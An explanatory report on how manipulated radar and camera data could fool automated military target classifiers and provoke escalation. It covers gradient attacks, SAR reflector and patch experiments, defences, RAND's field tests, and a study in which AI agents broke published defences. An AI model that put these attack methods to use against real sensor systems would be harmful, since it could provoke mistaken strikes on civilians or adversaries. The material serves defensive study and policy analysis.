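# Manipulated sensor data, automated military detection and the risk of triggered escalation

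## How a distorted signal could lead to a military response

Automated military detection uses software to judge whether a radar, camera or other sensor has picked up a missile, an aircraft or nothing of interest. Armed forces have relied on it for decades, chiefly in air defence and missile warning, where a weapon can arrive before anyone has looked through the raw data. Older programs follow rules that engineers wrote, while newer ones use machine learning, which adjusts a model until its answers match the labels on many examples. These models cope with much messier signals, but an adversary can sometimes deliberately make them fail. The fear is that someone could distort a signal so that a defensive system reports an attack that is not happening, and that the military response would start a wider conflict.

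Both the United States and China are expanding the role of software in their militaries. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon wants a new headquarters for drones and other autonomous systems to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, and found requests for software to sharpen sensor data, merge data from several sources and help officers choose targets. These requests show what the military wants, which may differ considerably from what it has, and most were for small projects with deadlines of three to six months. Even so, Probasco and colleagues recommend talks between Washington and Beijing on such decision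 aids to lower the chance of miscalculation.

### One signal, step by step

The detection chain runs from the sensor through processing, classification and alert to response. For example, a coastal air-defence radar might pick up an echo during a tense week between two neighbouring states.

A manipulator can deceive a radar without access to any computer, either by changing an object's shape or surface, which alters its echo, or by transmitting a signal that imitates an echo. The best protection against this is a second sensor of a different kind, such as a camera that would show an empty sky where the radar picks up a false echo. That protection is lost if both sensors depend on the same corrupted position data or the same faulty software. Engineers call this a common-cause error, in which one fault or manipulation misleads several sensors or systems at once.

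Processing software then strips out noise, joins successive echoes into a track and merges the track with information from elsewhere. Someone with access to the network could alter data at this stage, and once a false track has been merged, it may look as if several sources support it. An analyst could catch the error by checking the raw data, if they still exist. David Danks, a philosopher writing in IEEE Spectrum, pointed out that they may not, because designers are moving some of the computation onto the sensors, which may then pass on only the anomalies and discard the original image.

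A classifier then assigns the track to a category, such as "missile" or "not a missile", usually with a score. A classifier can give a high score to an input unlike anything in its training data, so a score of 0.83 for "missile" does not necessarily mean an 83 per cent chance that a missile is coming. Such errors can occur without interference. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. A manipulator tries to cause the same kind of failure at a chosen moment, by tailoring the input or tampering with the model beforehand. Testing the classifier under realistic conditions and checking whether the track moves as a missile would both reduce the risk.

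A system raises an alert or acts when the score exceeds its alarm threshold. The echo sets off an alert if the threshold is 0.8 but not if it is 0.9. Lowering the threshold reduces misses (real threats that raise no alert) but increases false alarms (alerts without a threat). Because real attacks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber true ones. If a system examines 10,000 harmless tracks a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, its crew gets ten false alarms a day and may go years without a true one. Such a crew learns to doubt its alerts, which protects against manipulation in quiet times. In a crisis, commanders have good reason to lower the threshold and take alerts seriously, so the same distortion is more likely to set off an alert and be believed.

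The response to an alert might be a call to another radar station, a fighter patrol or a missile launch. Operators, commanders and rules on the use of force can all stop an error at this stage if the people involved have time and reason to doubt the alert. Even with enough time, they may not doubt it, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is known as automation bias.

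The neighbouring state, meanwhile, has seen only a missile launch, not the false alarm behind it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a comparable misreading, in which an AI system patrolling a border mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire, or recommends doing so. Their example is hypothetical and involves no sabotage, but it shows how the other side can mistake an act meant to keep the peace for aggression. At this last step, only political safeguards remain, such as a hotline, a prompt admission of error or a government willing to wait.

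### Hiding a threat and inventing one

The standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST (2025) describes an adversarial example as an input that stays close to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker has chosen, and it files all attacks of this sort under "evasion". For questions of escalation that category is too wide, because it covers both hiding a bomber and inventing one. The narrower terms are these:

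- An evasion attack makes a real object go undetected or pass for something else. *Example:* a pattern laid over a parked warplane causes image-recognition software to overlook the aircraft.
- A false-target attack makes a system report a threat that is not there. *Example:* researchers altered a turtle so that an image classifier labelled it a rifle.
- Spoofing means sending a counterfeit signal that a receiver accepts as real. *Example:* a false radio message places a warship in waters it never entered.
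- Data poisoning corrupts the data from which a model learns or retrieves information. *Example:* an intruder relabels pictures of civilian buses as military vehicles before training.

The first two terms describe results and the last two describe methods, and either method can produce either result. Spoofing, for example, can make a nonexistent ship appear or hide a real ship's true position. Methods also differ in timing. According to NIST, poisoning happens during a model's training, which may be long before any crisis, whereas adversarial examples target a finished model in use.

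Anyone who wants to provoke a defensive response needs a false-target attack, because a successful evasion attack causes a miss and so produces no alert to act on. Evasion may help a real strike succeed, and that strike may start a war, but the defenders would then be responding to a real attack. A false-target attack is harder in one respect, because a false alarm, unlike a miss, gives every other sensor and officer in the chain something to check.

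Two invented scenarios show how much can depend on those officers. *AI and International Security*, a 2023 study by Puscas for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes an armed drone searching for a military convoy. In the first scenario, a third party has altered the labels that separate "enemy" from "non-enemy". The software flags civilian buses with a high confidence score, and the remote operators, pressed for time, approve a fatal strike. In the second, a rogue actor paints military insignia on the buses and various markings on the real targets, combining a false-target attack with an evasion attack. The software flags the buses and misses the convoy, but the operators recognise the buses, hold fire and switch the software off. These scenarios are illustrations, not evidence of how often real operators would notice such errors.

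### How much the machine may do alone

How far an error travels depends on the degree of automation. A system may advise a person who chooses the target, act unless a person stops it, or act alone. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American practice, defines three roughly matching categories. A "semi-autonomous" weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An "operator-supervised autonomous" weapon selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can intervene. An "autonomous" weapon needs no further intervention once activated, and this category formally includes operator-supervised weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches the first two categories to the common phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop".

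Software can have considerable influence even when its role is advisory. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank potential targets and choose when to fire, as long as the operator decides what to hit. A manipulated classifier can therefore shape the list from which the operator chooses. The degree of autonomy can also change without new hardware. Just Security cites the Altius drone, which its maker, Anduril, markets as able to run a whole mission under supervision. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, operators in the field still approved each engagement, but a wartime change in policy could remove that requirement.

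*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) stresses that US rules do not require a human in the loop, contrary to a common belief. The directive on autonomous weapons asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the directive exempts from this review supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vessels and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks. In these cases a supervisor has the least time to spot a false target. However, the exemption covers only materiel targets in local defence, and firing at an empty patch of sky may waste only the interceptor. The danger grows when the false target coincides with a real aircraft, or when the interceptor comes down across a border.

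The directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, and it tells designers to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. The goal is an acceptable level of such engagements, since a weapon that never fired would avoid them all but be useless. Setting an alarm threshold involves the same trade-off. The text may change, because by July 2026 a White House memorandum had given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update it.

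Danks favours keeping people in or on the loop because no intelligence officer would mistake a turtle for a rifle. But Danks doubts that this can work for surveillance, which produces too much data for people to review. A government may let only humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons and still have them rely on a summary produced by software. If the underlying data had been manipulated, they would be basing their decision on a distorted summary.

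### Why the other side might answer

A false alarm that leads one side to waste a missile becomes a war only if someone responds. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) gives the classic account of why they might. It asks whether two sides that both prefer peace could reason themselves into fighting. The later book version, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to, and each knows that the other has this fear.

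Schelling turned the burglar story into a game. Peace is worth 1 to each side and simultaneous attack is worth 0. In a successful surprise attack, the attacker gains *h* and the victim loses *h*; take *h* = 0.5. Each side also has some probability *P* of attacking when it should not, through madness or mistake. If *P* is 0.2 for both, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If *P* is 0.8, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack, though both would have done better in peace. Attacking becomes the better choice when *P* rises above 1 − *h*, here 0.5. Below that limit, perfect calculators would not fall into the story's spiral of suspicion, because each side can work out that the other has no sufficient reason to strike.

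Mutual fear of attack can feed on itself when both sides depend on warning systems that make mistakes. In Schelling's illustration, such a system may mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or an attacking plane for a seagull. A side that thinks an attack has become more likely will set its system to miss fewer attacks, which also means more false alarms. Since a false alarm may lead that side to launch its own forces, its neighbour is now in more danger and has reason to make the same adjustment. Schelling called such a system "the rational, mechanical counterpart of our nervousness in facing the burglar". Depending on the numbers, the adjustments either level off or keep escalating.

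Better detection also stabilises the game, because it reduces the gains from surprise. If *R* is the probability that a warning system recognises a real attack, the limit for two equal sides rises from 1 − *h* to 1 − (1 − *R*)*h*. With *h* = 0.5 and *R* = 0.8, it rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Automated detection can therefore be stabilising or destabilising, depending on whether it mainly prevents missed attacks or mainly adds false alarms.

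Two assumptions limit how well the model applies to manipulation. It assumes that a false alarm starts an all-out attack, although most defensive responses are far smaller. It also assumes that each side knows how error-prone the other's system is. In the model, a secret manipulation therefore frightens nobody until it causes a false alarm, while a publicly known weakness could make both sides more nervous even if nobody exploits it.

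Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears that the other will. Inadvertent escalation happens when an action makes a conflict grow though it was not meant to. For example, an officer may deliberately fire at a false target without intending to widen the war.

For a manipulated signal to end in such a conflict, four links must all hold:

1. Someone can change the input that reaches the system.
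2. The classifier errs in the needed direction, reporting a threat where there is none.
3. A military response follows.
4. The other side answers that response with force.

The overall probability is the product of the probabilities of the four links, each conditional on the earlier ones holding. If each were 50 percent, the whole sequence would succeed about once in sixteen attempts. Nobody has real figures for these probabilities, and a manipulator who waits for a crisis may make both the third and fourth links more likely to hold. The available cases test the links separately. Laboratory attacks on classifiers provide evidence about the first two links, and faked ship positions about the first. Accidental launches and mistaken shootdowns provide evidence about the third, though most involved no manipulator. Nuclear false warnings and war games help with the last two.

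## Small changes that mislead radar-image classifiers

Most open research on fooling military classifiers uses radar images of parked vehicles. The images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR). An aircraft or satellite sends out microwave pulses as it moves, and software combines the echoes into one detailed image of the ground. SAR works at night and through cloud and smoke. Metal corners that send the pulse straight back appear as bright points, and a grainy pattern called speckle covers the rest. The same tank can look quite different from the front and from the side.

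People find synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images hard to read. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAIPAS* that this helps an attacker in two ways. A military that collects many SAR images has to rely on software to interpret them, and a manipulation need not be subtle, because a human viewer may not know what the image should look like.

Software that names the object in a radar image is called automatic target recognition. Neural networks now do this much better than older statistical methods, but they need many labelled examples, and armed forces keep most of theirs secret. Outside researchers therefore depend heavily on MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a 1990s collection by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. It covers ten types of vehicle: eight fighting vehicles, such as the T-72 tank and the ZSU-23-4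 anti-aircraft gun, plus a bulldozer and a truck. Researchers usually train on 2,747 images and test on 2,425, each 128 by 128 pixels. Lemeire and colleagues used a different split to train five networks, each of which named between 98.8% and 99.7% of its test images correctly.

Those scores probably overstate how well the networks would do in the field. All MSTAR images of a given vehicle type show the same physical scene from different angles, with the vehicle near the centre, so a network can learn to recognise the ground instead of the vehicle. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SRAW-Attack*, mapped which parts of an image most influenced a network's answer and found that the background often had more influence than the target. Other models may rely less on the background. In *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026), a model of a different design drew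 much more information from the part of the image containing the vehicle than from the background. The same paper also simulated data poisoning by adding a different speckle pattern to the background for each vehicle type, leaving the vehicle untouched.

The standard MSTAR test also cannot measure how often a classifier reports a vehicle in an empty field, because its ten possible answers are all vehicles and none means "nothing here". Every error in the test is therefore one vehicle mistaken for another. Such an error may be serious, for example if the classifier labels a bulldozer as an anti-aircraft gun. The test contains no missiles or aircraft.

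### How tiny shifts add up

Attacks on these classifiers start from a simple optimisation problem. Let *x* be the pixel values of an image, *y* its correct label and *f* the classifier. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. The attacker looks for the change *d* that solves:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*), subject to |*d*ᵢ| ≤ *e* for every pixel *i*

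The limit *e* is the most any single pixel may change. Researchers often set it at 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image (about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1). This convention keeps the change hard for people to notice while making the test demanding. It does not describe what an adversary could do to a real radar.

Researchers call this attack untargeted because any wrong answer counts as success. An attacker who wants a false alarm needs a particular wrong answer, such as "missile", and so looks for the *d* that makes the loss for that label as small as possible. With the same limit and starting images, this attack can never succeed more often than an untargeted one, because every image wrongly labeled "missile" would also count as a success for the untargeted attack.

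Trying every possible change is hopeless, since an MSTAR image has 16,384 pixels. The gradient, written ∇*L*, offers a shortcut. It gives, for each pixel, the direction and speed at which the loss changes as that pixel becomes brighter. The one-step method that Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced in a 2015 paper, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by the full limit in whichever direction raises the loss:

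*d* = *e* × sign(∇*L*)

A linear classifier shows why this works. Suppose it takes 10,000 inputs, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is the log-odds that a track is a threat, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability. For a harmless track the sum is −2, so *p* is 12%. Some weights are positive and some are negative, and their average absolute value is 0.01.

Now an attacker shifts every input by 0.03, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each shift raises the log-odds by only 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003 on average, but 10,000 shifts together raise them by 3, from −2 to 1. The probability of "threat" rises from 12% to 73%.

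The size of the effect depends heavily on the number of inputs. With only 100 inputs and weights of the same size, the log-odds would rise by 0.03 and the probability would stay at about 12%. The effect depends just as much on the shifts all pushing the log-odds in the same direction. If a coin toss decided the direction of each shift, most of them would cancel out. If every weight were exactly 0.01 in size, the log-odds would then typically change by about 0.03, a hundredth of the change the attacker achieved with shifts of the same size. A classifier can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail when someone chooses the changes.

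Raising the alarm threshold gives limited protection. In the example, a score of 73% would not set off a system with a threshold of 0.8. The attacker would have to shift each input by 0.034 to reach 0.8, and by 0.042 to reach 0.9. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 therefore forces the attacker to make a change about a quarter larger, but it also makes the system miss more real threats. An attacker could also hide a real threat by shifting the inputs by 0.03 in the opposite directions, which would lower its score from 73% to 12%.

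Neural networks are not linear, but they often respond to small changes roughly as a linear model would, with the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient changes as the image changes, so stronger attacks take many small steps, recalculating the gradient at each one and pulling back any pixel that has gone past the limit. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD). Calculating the gradient requires access to the model. An attacker without access can train a substitute on similar data and hope that the errors carry over to the original model, which researchers call transfer.

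### What experiments on radar images have found

Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, attacked an undefended classifier on 500 MSTAR images. Without an attack, it identified 90% of them correctly. When each pixel could change by at most 0.002, the one-step method cut accuracy to 18% and PGD cut it to 7%. At a limit of 0.005, PGD cut it to zero. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, a change of 0.002 is about half of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, which is too small to see.

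But that classifier was unusually fragile. When the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 and took a majority vote over 100 noisy copies of each image, the share of correct answers fell from 90% to 29%, even without an attacker. Real radar images contain noise, so a system that failed this easily would be of little use, and its failure under attack is weak evidence of how a more carefully trained one would perform.

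Zhang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite view, arguing that because SAR images carry sparse information, an effective attack often needs distortions that a person could notice. They designed their method, SRAW, to avoid this by warping the image slightly instead of changing the brightness of pixels. It bends the background more than the vehicle. In tests on eight networks, with full access to each, SRAW caused errors on 78.6% of the images that the networks had classified correctly, ranging from 71% to 86% depending on the network. The one-step method averaged 69.8% and PGD 73.0%.

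SRAW was the least visible of nine attacks by two of three measures of image quality and ranked fifth by the third. Its images scored 0.57 on structural similarity, where identical images score 1, and those of the other eight attacks scored between 0.44 and 0.56. All nine attacks changed the images a lot by the standards of attacks on photographs. The visibility of these changes may not matter to a military that has no analyst looking at the image.

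Both experiments altered finished image files. To do the same to a real system, an attacker would have to break in somewhere between the sensor and the classifier, and anyone with that access might find it simpler to insert a complete fake image. Although the experiments are good evidence that classifiers can err, they are therefore weak evidence that someone could make these changes to a real system. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reproducing their warping in a physical scene would be difficult.

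The SAIPAS experiment comes closer to a physical attack. Lemeire and colleagues calculated how small metal reflectors placed on and around a vehicle would appear in a SAR image, then added the calculated echoes to MSTAR images. They assumed that the attacker knows the classifier and the radar's specifications but not the direction from which the radar will image the vehicle. With four reflectors, the classifier misclassified 69.1% of the images it had previously classified correctly. The figure was 40.7% with three reflectors and 82.2% with eight.

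A control experiment makes these figures more convincing. When the researchers placed four reflectors at random, still ensuring that one would be visible from every side, the error rate was only 7.4%, so bright spots alone did not confuse the classifier much. As in the linear example, the effect depended on choosing the change to suit the model, although a reflector changes a few pixels greatly rather than all of them slightly.

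A military would keep its classifier secret, but an attacker without full knowledge of it might still fool it. Lemeire and colleagues worked out reflector positions on one network and tested them on others. Against one of these, the success rate was 76.9%, higher than on the original network. Other combinations of networks gave considerably lower rates. However, all five networks had learned from the same MSTAR images, and an outsider would not normally have a military's training data.

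The simulation also makes the attack easier than it would be in practice. It ignores pulses that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle, as well as cases in which the vehicle blocks the radar's view of a reflector. It assumes that the reflectors are placed exactly, and the layout is no longer the best one once the vehicle shifts. According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody had yet published a demonstration of such an attack on a real SAR system in flight.

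All three experiments tested evasion. They started with a real vehicle and counted any wrong label as a success, which suits an attacker who wants to protect a tank. Lemeire and colleagues find such attacks appealing partly because they are stealthy and, unlike a missile or a laser, do not tend to escalate into physical conflict. This is plausible for hiding a vehicle, but it would not hold for an attack meant to make the other side fire.

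Some of the successful attacks may still have produced false targets. The MSTAR average includes the bulldozer and the truck, and for each of them eight of the nine possible wrong labels are fighting vehicles. That proportion reflects the dataset's choice of labels, however, and the averages do not report these cases separately. None of the three experiments tested the false-alarm scenario directly, which would mean starting from harmless scenes, many of them empty, and counting only the errors that end in "threat" with a score above the alarm threshold.

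### Training on attacked images

The most successful defence so far is adversarial training, which makes attacks part of the lessons. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters, *w*, to make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training makes the average loss small on the worst version of each image that the limit allows:

minimise over *w* the average of: max *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*), where |*d*ᵢ| ≤ *e* for every pixel

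In adversarial training, developers run an attack such as PGD on each batch of images and train the model to label the attacked versions correctly. This takes much longer than ordinary training, and the resulting models tend to be larger.

Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained three networks in this way on MSTAR. They measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated limit. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, robust accuracy was between 75% and 84%. The networks did much worse on a dataset of five ship types, labelling only about half of the images correctly without an attack and about 40% with one. The researchers also made one network 18 times smaller, which would help on a small satellite, and its robust accuracy on MSTAR fell by only 2.3 percentage points.

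These results rest on PGD alone, and a stronger attack would probably lower them. Robust accuracy is always an upper bound, because it depends on which attacks researchers have tried. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a model that scored 51% on ordinary photographs under PGD but 42% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A drop of the same size would put the MSTAR networks at roughly 67% to 75%, though the gap may differ for radar images.

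In a more extreme case from the same work, a network trained only against the one-step method kept 85% ordinary accuracy, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was zero. It had learned to handle only the changes that the one-step method produces, so someone who tested it only with that method would have thought it safe.

Most AutoAttack results are for photographs, for which researchers keep a public leaderboard of defended models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 leaderboard entries in July 2026. The table below gives the best leaderboard result for each of three sets of photographs and the range of results for the three networks that Wickramasinghe and colleagues trained on each set of radar images.

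| Images | Limit per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | AutoAttack |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | AutoAttack |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | AutoAttack |
| MSTAR (10 vehicle types) | 8/255 | 92.3–97.6% | 75.4–83.8% | PGD |
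| FUSAR-Ship (5 ship types) | 8/255 | 45.0–54.5% | 39.0–42.4% | PGD |

Models without adversarial training do far worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack pushed nearly all of them below 10% accuracy. The paper also cites a criticism that AutoAttack can alter images so much that the tampering is easy to detect.

Robust models are less accurate on unaltered images. The best undefended models reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, about 6 and 12 percentage points more than the most robust models. This gap is partly because robustness researchers often use older network designs. But when Bunzel compared each defended model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design, the defended models were still less accurate, by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The same may be true on MSTAR. Wickramasinghe and colleagues got 92.3% from an adversarially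 trained version of AlexNet, an early image network, while Lemeire and colleagues got 99.7% from an undefended version, though with a different split of the data.

Recent progress looks slow. In 2026, the newest model on the leaderboard was from 2024, though newer work exists elsewhere. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, describes an addition to existing networks that raised the robust accuracy of a small network by about five points, again with a modest loss of ordinary accuracy.

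This loss of accuracy could be reason enough not to use such a defence in a warning system. The crew in the earlier example got ten false alarms a day from 10,000 harmless tracks. If a defence against manipulation raised the error rate on those tracks by one percentage point, the crew would get 110. Because harmless tracks are much more common than attacks, a defence that reduces deliberate false alarms could easily increase the total. No study cited here has measured this for a military system, and the accuracy figures above combine all types of error.

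### A guarantee with a small radius

Unlike adversarial training, randomized smoothing offers proof, within limits, that a stronger attack will fail. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. A small enough change to the original image can alter the mix of answers only slightly, so it cannot overturn an answer that leads by a wide margin.

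Jeremy Cohen and colleagues gave the exact size of "sufficiently small" in 2019. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*₁ the probability of the most common answer across noisy copies and *p*₂ the probability of the runner-up. The answer is then certain to stay the same for any change shorter than the certified radius *R*:

*R* = (*s*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With *s* = 0.25, *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, and *R* is 0.32. The software estimates the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty.

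The defender's guarantee covers only changes whose total length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, is within the radius. Small shifts across many pixels add up, so the radius is much smaller than it sounds. Spread evenly over an image of 128 by 128 pixels, a length of 0.32 allows a shift of only 0.0025 per pixel. A shift of 8/255 in every pixel, the usual limit in the experiments above, has a length of 4.0, more than twelve times the radius.

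More noise would increase the radius, provided that the classifier can still recognise the object. On MSTAR, Brignac and colleagues found no noise level that protected the classifier and kept it accurate. With very light noise (*s* = 0.002), the smoothed classifier was right on 99% of unattacked images but only 11% of those attacked with PGD at a limit of 0.002. This is consistent with the theorem, because even if 99.9% of the noisy copies agreed, the certified radius would be about 0.006, and the attack's change could be about forty times as long. With ten times as much noise, the classifier was right only about 20% of the time, whether or not the images were attacked. A classifier trained on noisy images would probably have coped better.

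There is also a good deal that the guarantee does not cover, even when the radius is generous:

- It applies to changes in the image and takes no account of where they come from. A reflector that turns a few dark pixels bright, or a warp that moves every edge a little, can easily exceed the radius.
- It promises that the answer will not change, which is different from being right. If the classifier already takes a harmless object for a missile, smoothing certifies the false alarm.
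- It cannot help when the input is a faithful image of something false. A good decoy, or a counterfeit echo that matches a real missile's, gives the classifier exactly what it should label "missile".

On one network without a defence, the SRAW warping attack succeeded 82% of the time and PGD 79%. Randomized smoothing lowered these rates by only about two percentage points each. Adversarial training reduced PGD's success rate to 48%, but warping's only to 63%. The model had been trained on changes in brightness, not on warping. Similarly, *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten leaderboard models on photographs under several kinds of limit on the changes allowed, and found failures that a test with a single limit had missed.

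Brignac and colleagues propose replacing the random noise with a method better suited to radar. A generative model, which produces new images resembling those it learned from, redraws the vehicle as it might look from other angles, and the classifier votes on the redrawn views. With ten views, the classifier was right for 95% of unattacked images and 94% of images under the strongest PGD attack they tried. It also remained accurate under simulated changes to the radar echo itself, with 86% correct in the hardest case of one such attack. These scores are much higher than those of any adversarially trained network in the table, but the attacks in these tests targeted only the classifier, not the redrawing step. The researchers list attacks by someone who fully knows the defence as future work.

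### Why so many defences failed

There is good reason to withhold judgement until someone has run that test. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Researchers usually broke them in groups, because one method could defeat many at once, and individual studies broke eight, nine, ten and thirteen of them. Breaking a single defence is now so routine that researchers generally do not consider it publishable.

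Most of the defences that Carlini and colleagues describe train the classifier on attacked images, add a second classifier that rejects suspicious inputs, or clean the input to try to remove the attacker's change. Many of these defences looked strong in their original tests because they disabled the attack without fixing the weakness. For example, if a cleaning step makes the gradient uninformative, PGD can no longer use it to choose how to change the pixels, so the attack fails. The harmful changes still exist, and an attacker who knows about the cleaning step can look for them with a method that does not need the gradient. Adding a second classifier has a similar problem, since an attacker who knows about it can search for a change that deceives both classifiers.

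The reliability of a published figure therefore depends on the quality of the original tests. When researchers re-ran evaluations with AutoAttack, almost all the defences were weaker than first reported. For this reason, the leaderboard now excludes certain types of defence, including those that only interfere with the gradient.

This work used to require specialists. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do it by giving them the description and code of 51 real defenses and asking for images that would defeat each one. In March 2025, the best agent broke 21%. In the paper's later conference version, a group of agents together broke 37%. They broke 87% of simplified versions written as exercises, so untidy research code was an obstacle. These agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and current models can probably break more.

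## Whether such attacks work outside the laboratory: RAND's study and the Pentagon's test programmes

Most of the attacks described so far altered image files after the images had been recorded. Outside the laboratory, an adversary would have to change what the sensor itself picks up, often from a great distance and without seeing how the software responds. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) concluded that many of the research field's threat models (assumptions about what an attacker wants and can do) were unrealistic or contrived. They asked researchers who study an attack for security reasons to describe at least one realistic situation in which someone would use it.

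RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, studied the question from a military point of view in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022). The scenario is a near-future search in which the US military uses cameras, synthetic aperture radar (SAR) and intercepted communications to look for a valuable asset that the enemy is trying to hide. Software analyses each feed and combines the findings, and people check only the objects it reports. The team excluded attacks through the computer network, partly because an intruder there could do more harm than altering a few pixels would.

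RAND's researchers concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. Attackers need a lot of knowledge, the physical means are often impractical, and simpler tricks tend to work better. The team reproduced many published attacks but failed with others, and suspected that some results were cherry-picked. It left out false alarms and decoys because it lacked time and resources and because its sponsor preferred this, which leaves a large gap for questions of escalation. The findings on practical obstacles are still useful, since someone faking a threat would face most of the same ones.

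### An unknown model

The RAND team wanted to see how much less effective an attack is when the attacker works from a substitute instead of the military's own classifier. They trained a small network on the CIFAR-10 photographs and attacked it with the one-step gradient method, varying what the attacker knew. Without an attack, the network labelled 73% of the images correctly.

| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
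|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| The training data and the network design | 10% |
| The network design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Complete ignorance therefore reduced the attack's effect by only ten percentage points. When the team also blurred the images used to train the substitute, to imitate an opponent with a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose to only 20%.

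These figures probably overstate how well the attack would work in practice, because the attacker could change every pixel digitally. Both sides also took their images from the same very uniform collection, which may have made the substitute unusually similar to the original. A secret archive of radar images would be harder to imitate. Still, attacks have transferred in other settings, including Lemeire and colleagues' simulated radar reflectors. *PHANTOM* (2025), a study of distorted artwork that misleads connected cars' cameras, reports success rates above 90% and good transfer to detectors the attacker did not know.

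RAND's researchers advise the military to protect its models and training data, although by their own figures secrecy helps little. They also tested keeping spare models, so that the defender could switch if a spy stole the one in use. Splitting the training data among three models made each one weaker, and an attacker with no inside knowledge cut a model's accuracy to between 10% and 12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. Shuffling each image's pixels before classification made attacks much less effective but lowered the model's accuracy by 20%.

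### Distance, angle and weather

For its field test, the RAND team printed colourful patterns called adversarial patches and filmed a Jeep from a drone in high desert and dense foliage. Some patches were on the Jeep and others lay along its route. The team had full knowledge of all three detection models. When it added the patches digitally to existing images, detection rates fell almost to zero.

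The printed patches were much less effective. With the camera at an altitude of about 100 feet (30 metres), they kept the software from outlining the Jeep correctly. At higher altitudes, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared. A surveillance aircraft may be 250 kilometres away, and Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues estimate that a patch would then have to be at least as large as a football field, too large to use on a moving vehicle. The attacker also cannot choose the viewing angle. The defender can make the attack harder still by analysing each image at several sizes, because a pattern that works at one size rarely works at all of them.

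This was one small trial with imperfect models. Two had not been trained on desert scenes, none had a category for Jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. But the distance problem does not depend on these limitations, because a pattern cannot affect the software if the camera cannot capture it.

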